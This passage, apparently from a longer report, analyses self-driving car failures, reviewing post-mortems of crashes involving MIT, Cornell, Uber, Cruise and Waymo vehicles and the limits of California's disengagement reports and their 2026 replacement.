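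A car also has ways to stay safe without solving the detection problem in general. It can brake for any solid object in its path, however unfamiliar, and it needs to recognise novelty only where its usual response would be dangerous. An engineer who blames a crash on a proved limit of out-of-distribution detection would therefore have to show that the car's readings could not have revealed the danger in time at any reasonable speed.

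## Detailed reconstructions of single failures

Only the car's own record can settle a claim like that. A post-mortem is a detailed published reconstruction of one failure. It goes through the record moment by moment and explains what the software computed at each point. Post-mortems are usually the best source for answering the first of the five questions, whether anyone has located the cause. How far they answer the other four depends on who wrote them, what data the writers had and what they set out to learn.

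### Two university cars collide in 2007

In November 2007 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for driverless cars called the Urban Challenge. Eleven drove at the same time around the streets of a closed air base in California, mixed with human-driven traffic. About four and a half hours in, MIT's car, Talos, and Cornell's car, Skynet, collided at roughly walking pace. Both finished the race. The two teams then worked through the logs together, and *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller et al., 2008) describes what happened in each car's software.

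Skynet reached the junction first. Cornell's software built each lane by joining map points with straight lines, which cut off much of the lane in a sharp bend, and concrete barriers took up much of the rest. The planner kept the car within its lane, so tiny variations in the laser readings of the barriers were enough to make the turn look impossible, and the car kept braking. Then the tracking software assigned some readings to the wrong object, creating a false obstacle. It disappeared after about two seconds, but by then the planner had marked the lane as blocked and begun a recovery routine, which reversed the car by one length.

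Skynet tried the turn again, found no way through, and waited. As Talos came past on its left, another small variation in the readings made the path look clear, and Skynet drove forward. Its planner ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane as the software had drawn it. The laser scanners on Skynet's sides could not measure speed, so the software began tracking Talos as a moving object only one second before the impact.

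Talos should have waited in a queue. MIT's software stored lanes as valleys in a map of where the car could drive, and it levelled the ridge between two neighbouring lanes. Shortly before the junction the road narrowed from two lanes to one, but the levelling continued past that point and made the remaining lane three metres too wide. Talos used the extra width to drive past the official car following Skynet. It stopped at the line, detected no traffic approaching, and set off around Skynet.

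The software on Talos reported an object as moving only if its speed exceeded 3 metres per second. Skynet was moving at about half that speed, so Talos's planner treated it as a group of stationary objects and did not predict where it would go. Talos steered right to line up with the road ahead, and Skynet rolled into the gap. About half a second before the impact, Talos's planner could no longer find a safe path. Talos braked but kept following its last steering plan, which now led into Skynet.

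Fletcher and colleagues list seven contributing factors. They dismiss the wide lane as a gap in testing that "holds little to analyze further", but say the other six "were more than just bugs". The 3-metre threshold is an example. A moving car's sensors view parked objects from changing angles, so a patch of wall visible through a gap can look like a vehicle driving the other way. Lowering the threshold makes walls and parked cars appear to move, but raising it makes slow cars appear parked. Cornell handled the same kind of noisy data by estimating which reading belonged to which object, but this produced phantom obstacles instead.

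MIT's threshold came from an earlier repair. In the first half of 2007, its software still tried to identify which objects were vehicles. On one test run it briefly lost sight of a car, gave it a new identity number when it reappeared, treated it as a new arrival at the junction and drove off out of turn. The team then sorted all objects into moving and static, which removed that failure. But the change also left the software with no way to represent a car that is standing still but about to move. This led to a collision, which is the kind of harm elsewhere that the fourth question covers.

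The fifth question is whether the failure returns, and two other incidents from the same afternoon answer it. An hour and a half before colliding with Skynet, Talos had collided with another team's car, Caroline. Caroline was creeping towards Talos, whose software took it, too, for a stationary obstacle. Fifty minutes after the Skynet collision, Talos turned across the path of a third car, Ben, for a similar reason. The trouble with slow vehicles contributed to all three incidents, while the lane bug contributed to only one.

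After the race, the researchers ran a vehicle detector over Talos's recordings to see whether it would have helped. It detected Skynet and the official car in only a fraction of the frames, and it falsely detected cars among the trees. They point out that even a perfect detector would show only how a vehicle is moving now, and the important fact was that Skynet was about to pull away. These findings are good evidence that the problem was open for these two teams in 2007. They are weaker evidence about the whole field, since a student team with a race deadline has not tried every known method, and we can infer little from them about cars built two decades later.

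The paper is unusually open. Its authors came from rival teams that could check each other's version, and neither team ran a commercial ride service. MIT also published Talos's race logs and the software for viewing them, so a sceptical reader could replay MIT's side of the events.

### Lost history and late braking in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that does not assign blame, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of how the software interpreted the sensor data about her, which this table condenses.

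| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
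| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and in its path |

The sensors detected the woman from more than 100 metres away, and the software tracked her until the impact. But two rules in the prediction software made its predictions wrong.

One rule made the software discard an object's past positions whenever its classification changed. That left it with a single position, which is not enough to calculate a speed or direction. The other rule assigned goals to objects according to their class. The software expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to follow the lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no assigned goal either, but the software could predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Although she had been crossing the road steadily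 for several seconds, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object that was either stationary or travelling along the next lane.

The software computed that a collision was coming 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing hard braking. The delay was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard or the human operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when it began. When the delay ended, the braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash, and the design ruled out hard braking just to make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gently and hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

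The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down from about six seconds before the impact until about one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had a clear view throughout and probably enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

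The phrase "probable cause" is misleading for someone sorting failures into fixable and unsolved, because it concerns what would most directly have prevented this death in a car that needed supervision.

Uber fixed nearly everything on the list. Its software now kept an object's past positions when the classification changed, and it included crossing mid-block among a pedestrian's possible goals. Uber removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to soften a crash it couldn't avoid, and let the braking build up four times as fast. It also stopped disabling the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

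A rough calculation shows that, of these repairs, predicting her path earlier mattered most. Faster braking alone would have made the crash much less severe but would not have prevented it. Uber had capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and had limited how quickly it could build up to 5 metres per second squared in each second. Assuming the brakes respond instantly, a car that began braking within those limits 1.2 seconds before the impact, with no delay, would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the faster build-up and the same cap, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

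Uber tested this by simulating the crash with its September 2018 software. The new version recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her. So the engineers could reproduce the failure and eliminate it, at least in a simulation they ran themselves of a scene they already knew in detail.

There is less evidence about variants. Keeping an object's history is a general repair that should help whenever the software switches between two classes, whether the object is a bicycle, a pram or a wheelchair. Adding mid-block crossing to the list of goals is a narrower repair because it supplies only one missing goal. People also stop halfway, turn back for something they dropped, or wait on the line between two lanes for a gap. Predicting which of these a particular person will do next remained an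 unsolved problem after the repair.

Uber also did not show that the repairs caused no harm elsewhere. It reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it had limited its tests to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. In Tempe the cars had driven at up to 45 mph, and a needless emergency stop is much more dangerous at that speed.

The NTSB depended on Uber for the software's internal data, which Uber's staff played back for the investigators. But the investigators also had evidence that Uber did not control, including the Volvo's factory recorders, the operator's phone records and a night-time visibility test by police at the scene. They published their factual reports in a public docket. The simulation had no such cross-check, so its results depend on Uber's account.

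### A misplaced impact in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her. California suspended the company's permits three weeks later, accusing it of not disclosing the dragging. Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to review its dealings with regulators, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the state's utilities commission, the technical one with many passages blacked out.

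The taxi and a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left had just pulled away from a red light. A woman stepped onto the far crosswalk against her signal, walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

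Exponent explains the second movement precisely. After a collision, Cruise's software chose between an emergency stop and pulling over, depending partly on which side of the car had been hit. It worked out the side from the object's last tracked position. By then the car's body hid almost all of the woman from the lidar, apart from one raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over.

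Even then the car could have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and searched for another. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software detected them briefly but did not act on it. The car stopped because her body resisted its motion, which made the wheels turn at different speeds, and the software interpreted this as a mechanical problem. Otherwise it might have driven on for up to 100 feet.

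Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the Cruise crash. In the terms of the two safety standards, this was mostly a performance insufficiency, as Koopman (2024) also observes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The crash looks similar to the one in Tempe, but the insufficiency was different. Cruise's software also lost its classification of the pedestrian, but after a collision it treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person, so the missing label did not affect what it did next. Its error was about where she was, so Uber's repair for changing labels would not have been enough to prevent it.

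Correcting the map label would be easy and would have kept this car still on this street, but Koopman thinks it is a poor fix to rely on because maps will always contain errors. *Anatomy* and the shorter *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) both favour a more robust remedy, which is to keep the car still after it has hit a possible person until a remote assistant has looked. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then. Keeping the car still works wherever the person is lying, so it also covers variants of this accident. It would block some traffic after minor bumps, and Cruise was already under heavy criticism for cars that blocked streets. On this evidence, the dragging was a fixable defect, and fixing it did not require solving the harder problem of perceiving a person underneath a car.

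The first impact is harder to classify, and the published accounts disagree about it. According to Exponent's summary, the taxi might not have been able to avoid her "even if the ADS [automated driving system] had reacted" to the Nissan hitting her. Yet Exponent also calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in the taxi's lane, would have prevented any contact. The actual command came 0.25 seconds before. Koopman concludes from this that it was physically possible for the taxi to stop in time.

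The published speeds support Koopman's side more strongly than that. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. At that moment the taxi was travelling at 17.6 mph, about 23 metres from where it would strike her. After a half-second delay, it could have stopped in that distance by braking at 1.6 metres per second squared, about as hard as in an ordinary stop at a traffic light. It is difficult to see how the collision could have been unavoidable for a car that reacted to the Nissan's crash, unless the reason is in the blacked-out pages just before the calculation.

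Exponent's comparison with human drivers is better supported. It estimates that people need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, a total longer than the 2.9 seconds available. Koopman objects that the standard of comparison keeps changing. While the woman was walking through the taxi's lane, the taxi sped up by 8 mph because its software predicted with high confidence that she would be gone in time. California requires drivers to slow down for a person on a crosswalk. If a company trusts its car's forecasts enough to accelerate towards someone, it cannot easily use human reaction times as a defence when a forecast is wrong.

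The most revealing moment came 4.8 seconds before the impact, by which time the software's forecasts for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with the two colliding. The planner compared each forecast with the taxi's path, but it did not consider what would happen if the Nissan hit the pedestrian. Engineers could fairly easily make it compare the forecasts with each other. But in a city centre the forecast paths of cars and pedestrians cross all the time, usually because someone is about to wait or hurry, and a taxi that braked every time would brake needlessly, as it would for steam. To use the comparison well, the software has to predict which of these near-conflicts the people involved will resolve themselves, which is much the same problem as in Tempe and at the junction in 2007.

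Cruise's staff disagreed at the time. The reports quote some of them calling the need to track a pedestrian through such an event an "insane hypothetical", and the chief executive called it an extremely rare edge case. The exact sequence is surely rare, but it also fits a much broader description, a crash in the next lane that sends something into the car's path. Engineers don't have to foresee the exact sequence to make a car slow down for that kind of crash.

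Outsiders had to take the underlying data on trust. Exponent relied on information from Cruise and said it could not guarantee that the information was accurate or complete. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, that Exponent is known for working with defendants, and that the redactions conceal even the number of cameras on the car. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. Still, the unredacted numbers were enough for an engineer with no access to the car to dispute one of the main conclusions. The published analysis covers the causes of the crash but not the repair. A month after the crash, Cruise recalled 950 cars, but readers of these reports cannot tell whether the new software coped with variants of the crash.

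### Asking for help when everyone else is asking

The car would not have dragged the woman in San Francisco if it had waited for a remote assistant. But cars that wait for help can hold up traffic, as happened in the same city two years later. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and a number of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions.

Waymo published its own explanation a few days later. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, and by the company's count they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote assistants to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo said it had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and would now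 give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

This can happen even if no individual car does anything wrong. Suppose Waymo's 70 or so assistants each answer one request a minute. If 500 cars ask within the same minute, the last waits about seven minutes, and it may have to ask again at the next junction where the lights are out. On an ordinary day, one broken traffic light would add very little to the same staff's work. Koopman, Kane and Black raised the same objection to treating surprises as independent, using a blizzard as their example rather than a blackout.

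The immediate cause, a confirmation rule that did not suit a large fleet, looks fully fixable. Engineers can reproduce it by replaying the day's requests under different rules and staffing levels. But changing the rule could let more driving errors through. Some of the checks presumably caught a car that was about to misjudge a junction, and a car that asks less often will have to get more of these decisions right alone. In its explanation, Waymo did not say how often assistants had overruled the cars, which an outsider would need to know to weigh that risk.

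Changing the rule leaves a wider version of the problem. An earthquake or a flood could confuse a whole fleet in ways that information about power cuts does not cover, and might disrupt the mobile network that connects the cars to their remote assistants. Remote assistance works best when cars need help one at a time. An operator can prepare for many cars needing help at once by adding staff or by using cars that can get out of the way unaided, but a single blackout is a weak test of either measure.

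### How fast a careful driver would have been going

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the child ran into the road from behind a tall, stopped SUV, and that the car detected the child at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The injuries were minor. Waymo added that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

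Unlike the other post-mortems, this one describes no defect. It argues that the car did better than a good human driver would have, which is plausible as far as reaction time goes. The comparison's weak point is that it puts the modelled human "in the same situation", which includes the car's approach speed. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car had been driving cautiously enough. It noted that the collision happened during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

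By the stopping-distance formula, braking over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6², or 253, and the square root of 253 is about 16. If the car had approached at just under 16 mph and begun braking at the same point, it would have stopped before reaching the child.

The same reasoning applies to the human in the model. A driver who brakes as hard as the car, at 8 metres per second squared, would hit the child at 14 mph by starting to brake about a quarter of a second later than the car did. The same driver would have stopped in time if approaching at about 12 mph. These figures are approximate because they ignore the child's own movement and treat "under 6" as 6. But they show that Waymo's comparison and the regulator's question can both be reasonable, since the car reacted faster than a person, but a person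 who had slowed down for the school might not have hit anyone.

The immediate event is therefore avoidable at 15 mph and close to unavoidable in principle at 17 mph. Engineers know how to make a car drive more slowly past parked vehicles outside a school. It is harder to make the car recognise every place that needs such caution, including those with no school on the map, without crawling past every parked van in the city.

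Outsiders can examine the method behind Waymo's model, because the company published it, but the inputs come from the car's logs: when the child became visible, how fast the child was running, and where the car was at that moment. The other half of the comparison, how fast careful parents drive past the double-parked cars, is missing but would be easier to get. Anyone with a speed gun could measure it on that street at drop-off time.

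## What disengagement reports record and leave out

Companies and investigators publish post-mortems of only a handful of failures, mostly ones that had already made the news. For over a decade from 2014, California collected records of many smaller failures by requiring companies that tested self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual control during testing, started by the system or the test driver. Most end without a crash. In *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, IEEE Spectrum counted 2,578 disengagements in the reports for 2016, none of which led to an accident.

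Such a record could in principle show which failures stop after a repair and which recur. But California ended the requirement in April 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reports had not provided meaningful insight into safety.

### Which events and miles counted

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined "disengagement" more narrowly than everyday usage does. A company had to report a switch to manual control if the automated technology had failed, or if safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. For a test car without a driver, the company had to report a deactivation needed for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

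Suppose a test car is approaching the cyclist and the delivery van from the earlier example. If the lidar stops sending data and the software hands over to the driver, the company has to report a failure. If the driver grabs the wheel because the car is about to pass the cyclist too closely, the company has to report a safety takeover. It doesn't have to report a takeover to park at the end of the shift. A takeover is harder to classify when the driver acts because the gap looks a little tight, but the car might have moved left a second later. Whether safety required that takeover depends on what the car would have done next, which nobody saw.

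Every company with a testing permit filed a report by January 1 each year, covering the twelve months to the end of November. For each disengagement, the report gave the type of road, whether a driver was on board, who or what had started the disengagement, and a plain-language description of what caused it. It also gave each car's monthly automated mileage. Companies did not have to report the software version, the repair, or whether the same thing had happened before. The reports therefore addressed only one of the five questions, whether anyone had located the cause, and companies could answer it in a few words.

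Much of the driving was also exempt from reporting. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), companies did not have to report simulations, driving on private roads or in other states, or tests of systems below Level 3. This exempted Uber's testing in Tempe, Arizona, and Tesla's driver assistance, which a human supervises. CBT News found that Tesla had reported only 562 miles of automated testing in California since 2016, and none after 2019.

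The largest exemption was for deployment, the stage when a company may offer its cars for public use. Companies had to report disengagements during driverless testing but not during driverless taxi service under a deployment permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Over roughly the same period, all companies together reported less than 25 million test miles. A company could therefore stop reporting disengagements for its service at about the time its cars became good enough to carry the public, when their remaining failures would be most informative about the long tail.

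The last annual reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when companies logged more than 9 million test miles, about 4.2 million of them driverless. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives the previous year's total as 4,498,066 miles, of which 552,895 were driverless. When the DMV announced the latest mileage, it gave no total for disengagements and said the reports were not designed for comparing companies. Comparison had also become harder because nearly half the miles were driven with no driver on board who could take over.

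### What happened when Google replayed its takeovers

Google's first report covered 424,331 miles between September 2014 and November 2015, about 92% of the automated miles that companies reported in California for that period. It listed 341 disengagements. In 272 of them the car detected a failure in its own technology, and in the other 69 the driver took over for safety.

Google then used simulations to estimate what would have happened if the drivers had not taken over in those 69 cases. Its engineers started each simulation from the recorded scene, left the software in control, and used models of the other road users to predict their responses. The car touched something in 13 of the 69 simulations, and in two of those 13 it touched traffic cones.

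| What one counts | Number | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| All reported disengagements | 341 | 1,244 |
| Failures the car detected | 272 | 1,560 |
| Safety takeovers | 69 | 6,150 |
| Simulated contacts | 13 | 32,641 |

The simulated contacts are more useful than the takeovers because they depend less on how cautious the drivers were. According to Robohub, companies typically tell safety drivers to disengage if they have any doubts, and what counts as a doubt varies between drivers and companies. A nervous driver might double the number of takeovers, but most of the extra ones would end without contact in simulation.

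The contacts also became rarer. Google's cars had eight of the 13 in roughly 53,000 miles in 2014, or one every 6,600 miles or so, and the other five in about 370,000 miles in 2015, or one about every 74,000 miles. If the true rate had stayed the same, the chance of eight or more of the 13 falling in 2014 would have been only about one in 20,000. So the software had improved, the driving had become easier, or both, and Google's mileage doesn't show how much each contributed.

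Replaying a takeover in simulation has several weaknesses. Once the simulated car leaves the path the real car took, the recorded sensor readings no longer match its position, so engineers have to generate new ones. If the simulated cyclists are better at dodging than real ones, the simulation misses collisions. Checking only for collisions also misses other serious software mistakes, such as running a red light at an empty junction. Outsiders also had to trust Google's simulator, whereas anyone could replay the MIT team's race logs.

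The 13 contacts also provide no information about the 272 failures that the cars detected themselves. Such failures can be dangerous without a driver, even if they are false alarms. The California State Assembly's briefing describes a 2021 crash in which a diagnostic function on a Pony.ai test car may have mistaken a harmless rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location. The driving system shut down, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. If an alert test driver had been at the wheel, the shutdown might have been recorded only as a disengagement in an annual report.

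### What "perception discrepancy" identifies

Google attributed 119 of its 341 disengagements to a "perception discrepancy" and 80 to a "software discrepancy". It used similar labels after the project became Waymo. The Robot Report lists the causes in the company's filing for 2017:

| Label | Disengagements |
|---|---|
| Unwanted maneuver | 19 |
| Perception discrepancy | 16 |
| Hardware discrepancy | 13 |
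| Software discrepancy | 9 |
| Incorrect prediction of other road users | 5 |
| Recklessly behaving road user | 1 |

The labels describe different kinds of things. An unwanted maneuver is something the car did, and any module could have caused it. "Perception discrepancy" and "incorrect prediction" refer to parts of the software, while a reckless road user is something the car encountered. The Robot Report concluded that technology failures caused 98.4% of the disengagements, a figure that includes every disengagement except those attributed to a reckless road user.

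"Perception discrepancy" therefore identifies only the broad part of the system where a failure occurred. The label would cover both the car whose camera clock ran 80 milliseconds late and the car that braked for steam, although engineers could correct the first defect in an afternoon and the second might be an open problem. The label can also mislead about where the failure occurred, since someone writing a one-line report on the Tempe crash could reasonably have blamed either Uber's perception software or its prediction software.

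Researchers have nevertheless tried to extract causes from the reports. The best-known attempt is *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), by Subho Banerjee and colleagues at the University of Illinois. They categorized the descriptions in 5,328 disengagement reports, which covered 1,116,605 miles from 2014 to 2016, and attributed 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems that perceive the road and decide how to drive.

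That percentage mostly describes the weaker cars in the sample. Google and Waymo drove about 95% of the miles but reported 465 of the disengagements, or about 9%. The other companies reported 4,863 disengagements in roughly 56,000 miles, or about one every 12 miles. A test car that disengages this often probably still has many ordinary defects, and their proportions are a poor guide to which problems will remain once it can drive thousands of miles unaided.

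A failure attributed to machine learning may still be fixable. Koopman's early perception system had trouble with people in yellow clothing. This was a machine-learning failure, and adding suitable training examples is a known remedy for that kind of gap. A bad hand-written rule can be harder to replace if the engineers have no better rule, as MIT's team found with its speed threshold.

Francesca Favarò and colleagues were more cautious in *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (2018). They studied trends, triggers and mileage in the same kind of reports, described the companies' data as fragmented, and identified several shortcomings in the regulations. There was still no common list of causes six years later, when the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) made building an initial one from California's reports the first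 task of its study. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (2025) examined disengagements and mileage again.

These labels also cannot support a Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next disengagement is of a new kind. In Waymo's filing for 2017, which covers 63 disengagements, only one of the six labels appears once, which would put that chance at 1.6%. If each disengagement had a different underlying cause, the estimate would be 100%. With a field for "same cause as an earlier event", Waymo's engineers could have narrowed that range for everyone else without revealing much about the software.

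### The dispute over miles per disengagement

Journalists usually just divided each company's miles by its disengagements. The Verge reported that Nuro, a delivery company, had driven 68,762 miles in 2019 with 34 disengagements, or one every 2,022 miles. Companies also cited their disengagement rate when it was favorable. Waymo (2017) presented its annual report as one indication that its cars were making progress. Waymo's rate had fallen from 0.80 disengagements per thousand miles in the first report to 0.20 in the second.

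Cautious takeovers can swamp real errors in the miles-per-disengagement figure. Suppose a test car makes 10 real errors in 100,000 miles. If its drivers take over and log only those, the company reports one disengagement every 10,000 miles. If they also take over 100 times out of caution and the company reports every takeover, the figure drops to one every 909 miles, although the software is the same. Now suppose the next version makes 30 real errors over the same distance, but the drivers have relaxed and make only 20 cautious takeovers. The company then reports one disengagement every 2,000 miles, more than double the previous figure, even though the software makes three times as many errors.

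Apple's report for 2018 contained a more extreme example. Its cars disengaged about once every 1.1 miles that year, partly because its drivers took over whenever the car met a situation beyond its proven abilities. In July, Apple began to count what it called important disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. There were 28 of these in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles, a difference too large to be explained by better software.

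Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, argued in a 2020 essay, *The Disengagement Myth*, that disengagements do not show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Drivers may take over out of caution or courtesy, he wrote, and driving on a wide suburban road is much easier than driving in a crowded city centre. Cruise tested mainly in San Francisco, so Vogt had an interest in making the point about driving conditions, but arithmetic supports it. If a car disengages once every 1,000 miles in the city and once every 100,000 miles on freeways, a company that splits its driving equally between the two will average about 1,980 miles per disengagement. If the company moves to 90% freeway driving, the average rises to about 9,170 miles, even if the car has not improved.

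Google had objected earlier, in its 2015 report, when Chris Urmson was leading the project. It wrote that it aimed to gather as much data as possible while driving safely, and that it deliberately set a low threshold for disengaging. Minimizing disengagements would work against that aim. A company under pressure to report few disengagements could drive only on easy roads or, worse, encourage its drivers to wait a little longer before taking over.

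A trend within one company is more informative than a comparison between companies, if the company keeps its roads and its instructions to drivers roughly the same. Engineers analyse such trends with reliability-growth models, curves that describe how failures become rarer as a team finds and repairs defects. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied several of these models to 51 months of Waymo's testing. They checked how accurate each model's forecasts were, corrected the forecasts accordingly, and concluded that the method could help companies plan their tests.

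The simplest growth curve makes the total number of disengagements proportional to a power of the miles driven. Google and Waymo had reported 341 disengagements by 424,331 miles and 465 by 1,060,199 miles, which gives an exponent of about 0.34. On that curve, Waymo would have had 47 more disengagements over the 352,545 miles it drove in 2017, but it reported 63. Chance could account for much of the gap. Still, the average distance between disengagements rose only from about 5,100 miles to 5,600, after quadrupling the year before.

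The slowdown has at least two possible explanations. Waymo might have fixed the common defects and been left with a long tail of rare ones, as in Koopman's argument, which would be evidence of an open problem. Or it might have begun testing on harder streets, which might be a sign of confidence in the software. The totals fit both explanations equally well.

The objections rule out ranking companies by the figure, but they don't justify ending the reports. In *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, Consumer Watchdog praised the DMV for publishing them, calling them "the only way the public can find out" what happens when companies test on public roads. The causes it found included poor lane markings, emergency vehicles and a failure to detect a traffic light. Hawkins, in *California's self-driving car reports are imperfect, but they're better than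 nothing*, considered the reports the public's best glimpse into road testing.

Mandatory reports are useful mainly because companies cannot publish only their successes. Even Google's replay, the most useful analysis in any of these filings, appeared in a report that the law required Google to file. Most of the industry's complaints concern a single ratio, and the DMV could have addressed many of them by asking for better information about each event, such as whether the takeover was precautionary and what the car would otherwise have done.

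### What replaced the reports in 2026

The California DMV replaced disengagements with several other measures. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules on April 28, the day they took effect. Under the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reporting began on August 26 and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30. No annual disengagement report will cover the months after November 2025, so at least eight months of testing may have no comparable public record.

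| | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagements (old rule) | Yearly | Yearly | Not required |
| System failures | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, if a human has to be ready to take over |
| Immobilizations | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly, for driverless cars |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

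Companies must also send the DMV their federal crash reports, whatever permit they hold. The quarterly reports on deployed cars are an improvement, since the old rule required none. *CA AB3061*, a 2024 bill in the California Legislature, would have required quarterly summaries of miles travelled and unplanned stops, and the new rules require much of the same reporting.

The California DMV's reasons for dropping disengagements are less convincing. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV wrote that the old rule had required companies to report any deactivation, including precautionary or routine ones. But the rule defined disengagements as only technology failures and takeovers needed for safety. When the DMV introduced that definition in 2014, it said it wanted to keep routine disengagements out of the reports, a remark that Google quoted in its first filing. Some companies probably did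 report too much, but the DMV could have enforced the existing definition. Instead it accepted comments from the industry, which it described as collectively opposed to expanding disengagement reporting.

The new category for cars with a test driver is a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines it as a malfunction that prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies report it only if the test driver takes over in response.

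The word "malfunction" could exclude many of the failures most relevant here. If a car misjudges a cyclist because of a performance insufficiency, a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned. Under the old rule, the event was clearly a reportable disengagement if the driver had to step in to protect the cyclist. The new rule does count situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited" as system failures, and it lists construction, weather and the actions of other road users among the causes. The DMV may therefore intend a broad reading, but until it says so, two companies could report the same event differently.

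In other respects the new reports are better. Companies have to report every system failure, even if their own simulations predict that no collision would have happened without the takeover. They also have to give the time of each event and its coordinates to four decimal places, which locates it to within about 11 metres. If the DMV publishes these details, outsiders could see whether a car keeps failing at the same junction after a supposed repair. Companies still describe the cause using broad categories, such as "type of software issue", and a plain-language explanation.

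The hard-braking reports could help identify cars that brake for steam. A company must report a braking event if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. It must also record the type of object that made the car brake, with "no recognized object" as an option. A cluster of such events on cold mornings near one manhole would be easy to spot. But the rule covers only roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher, so many city streets with manholes are exempt. The DMV originally proposed that permit applications include the cause of each braking event and what the company had done about it, but dropped both requirements because they would have taken too much manual work.

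Driverless cars have no test driver, so companies report when the cars become immobilized. According to the California State Assembly's briefing, a car is immobilized when it stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and a human has to retrieve it or drive it away, on the spot or remotely. Companies report how long the car was stopped, how they moved it, and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle, but the form has no field for the cause. They must also report whether several of their cars were stuck within 50 metres of one another, which should help reveal failures that affect a whole fleet at once.

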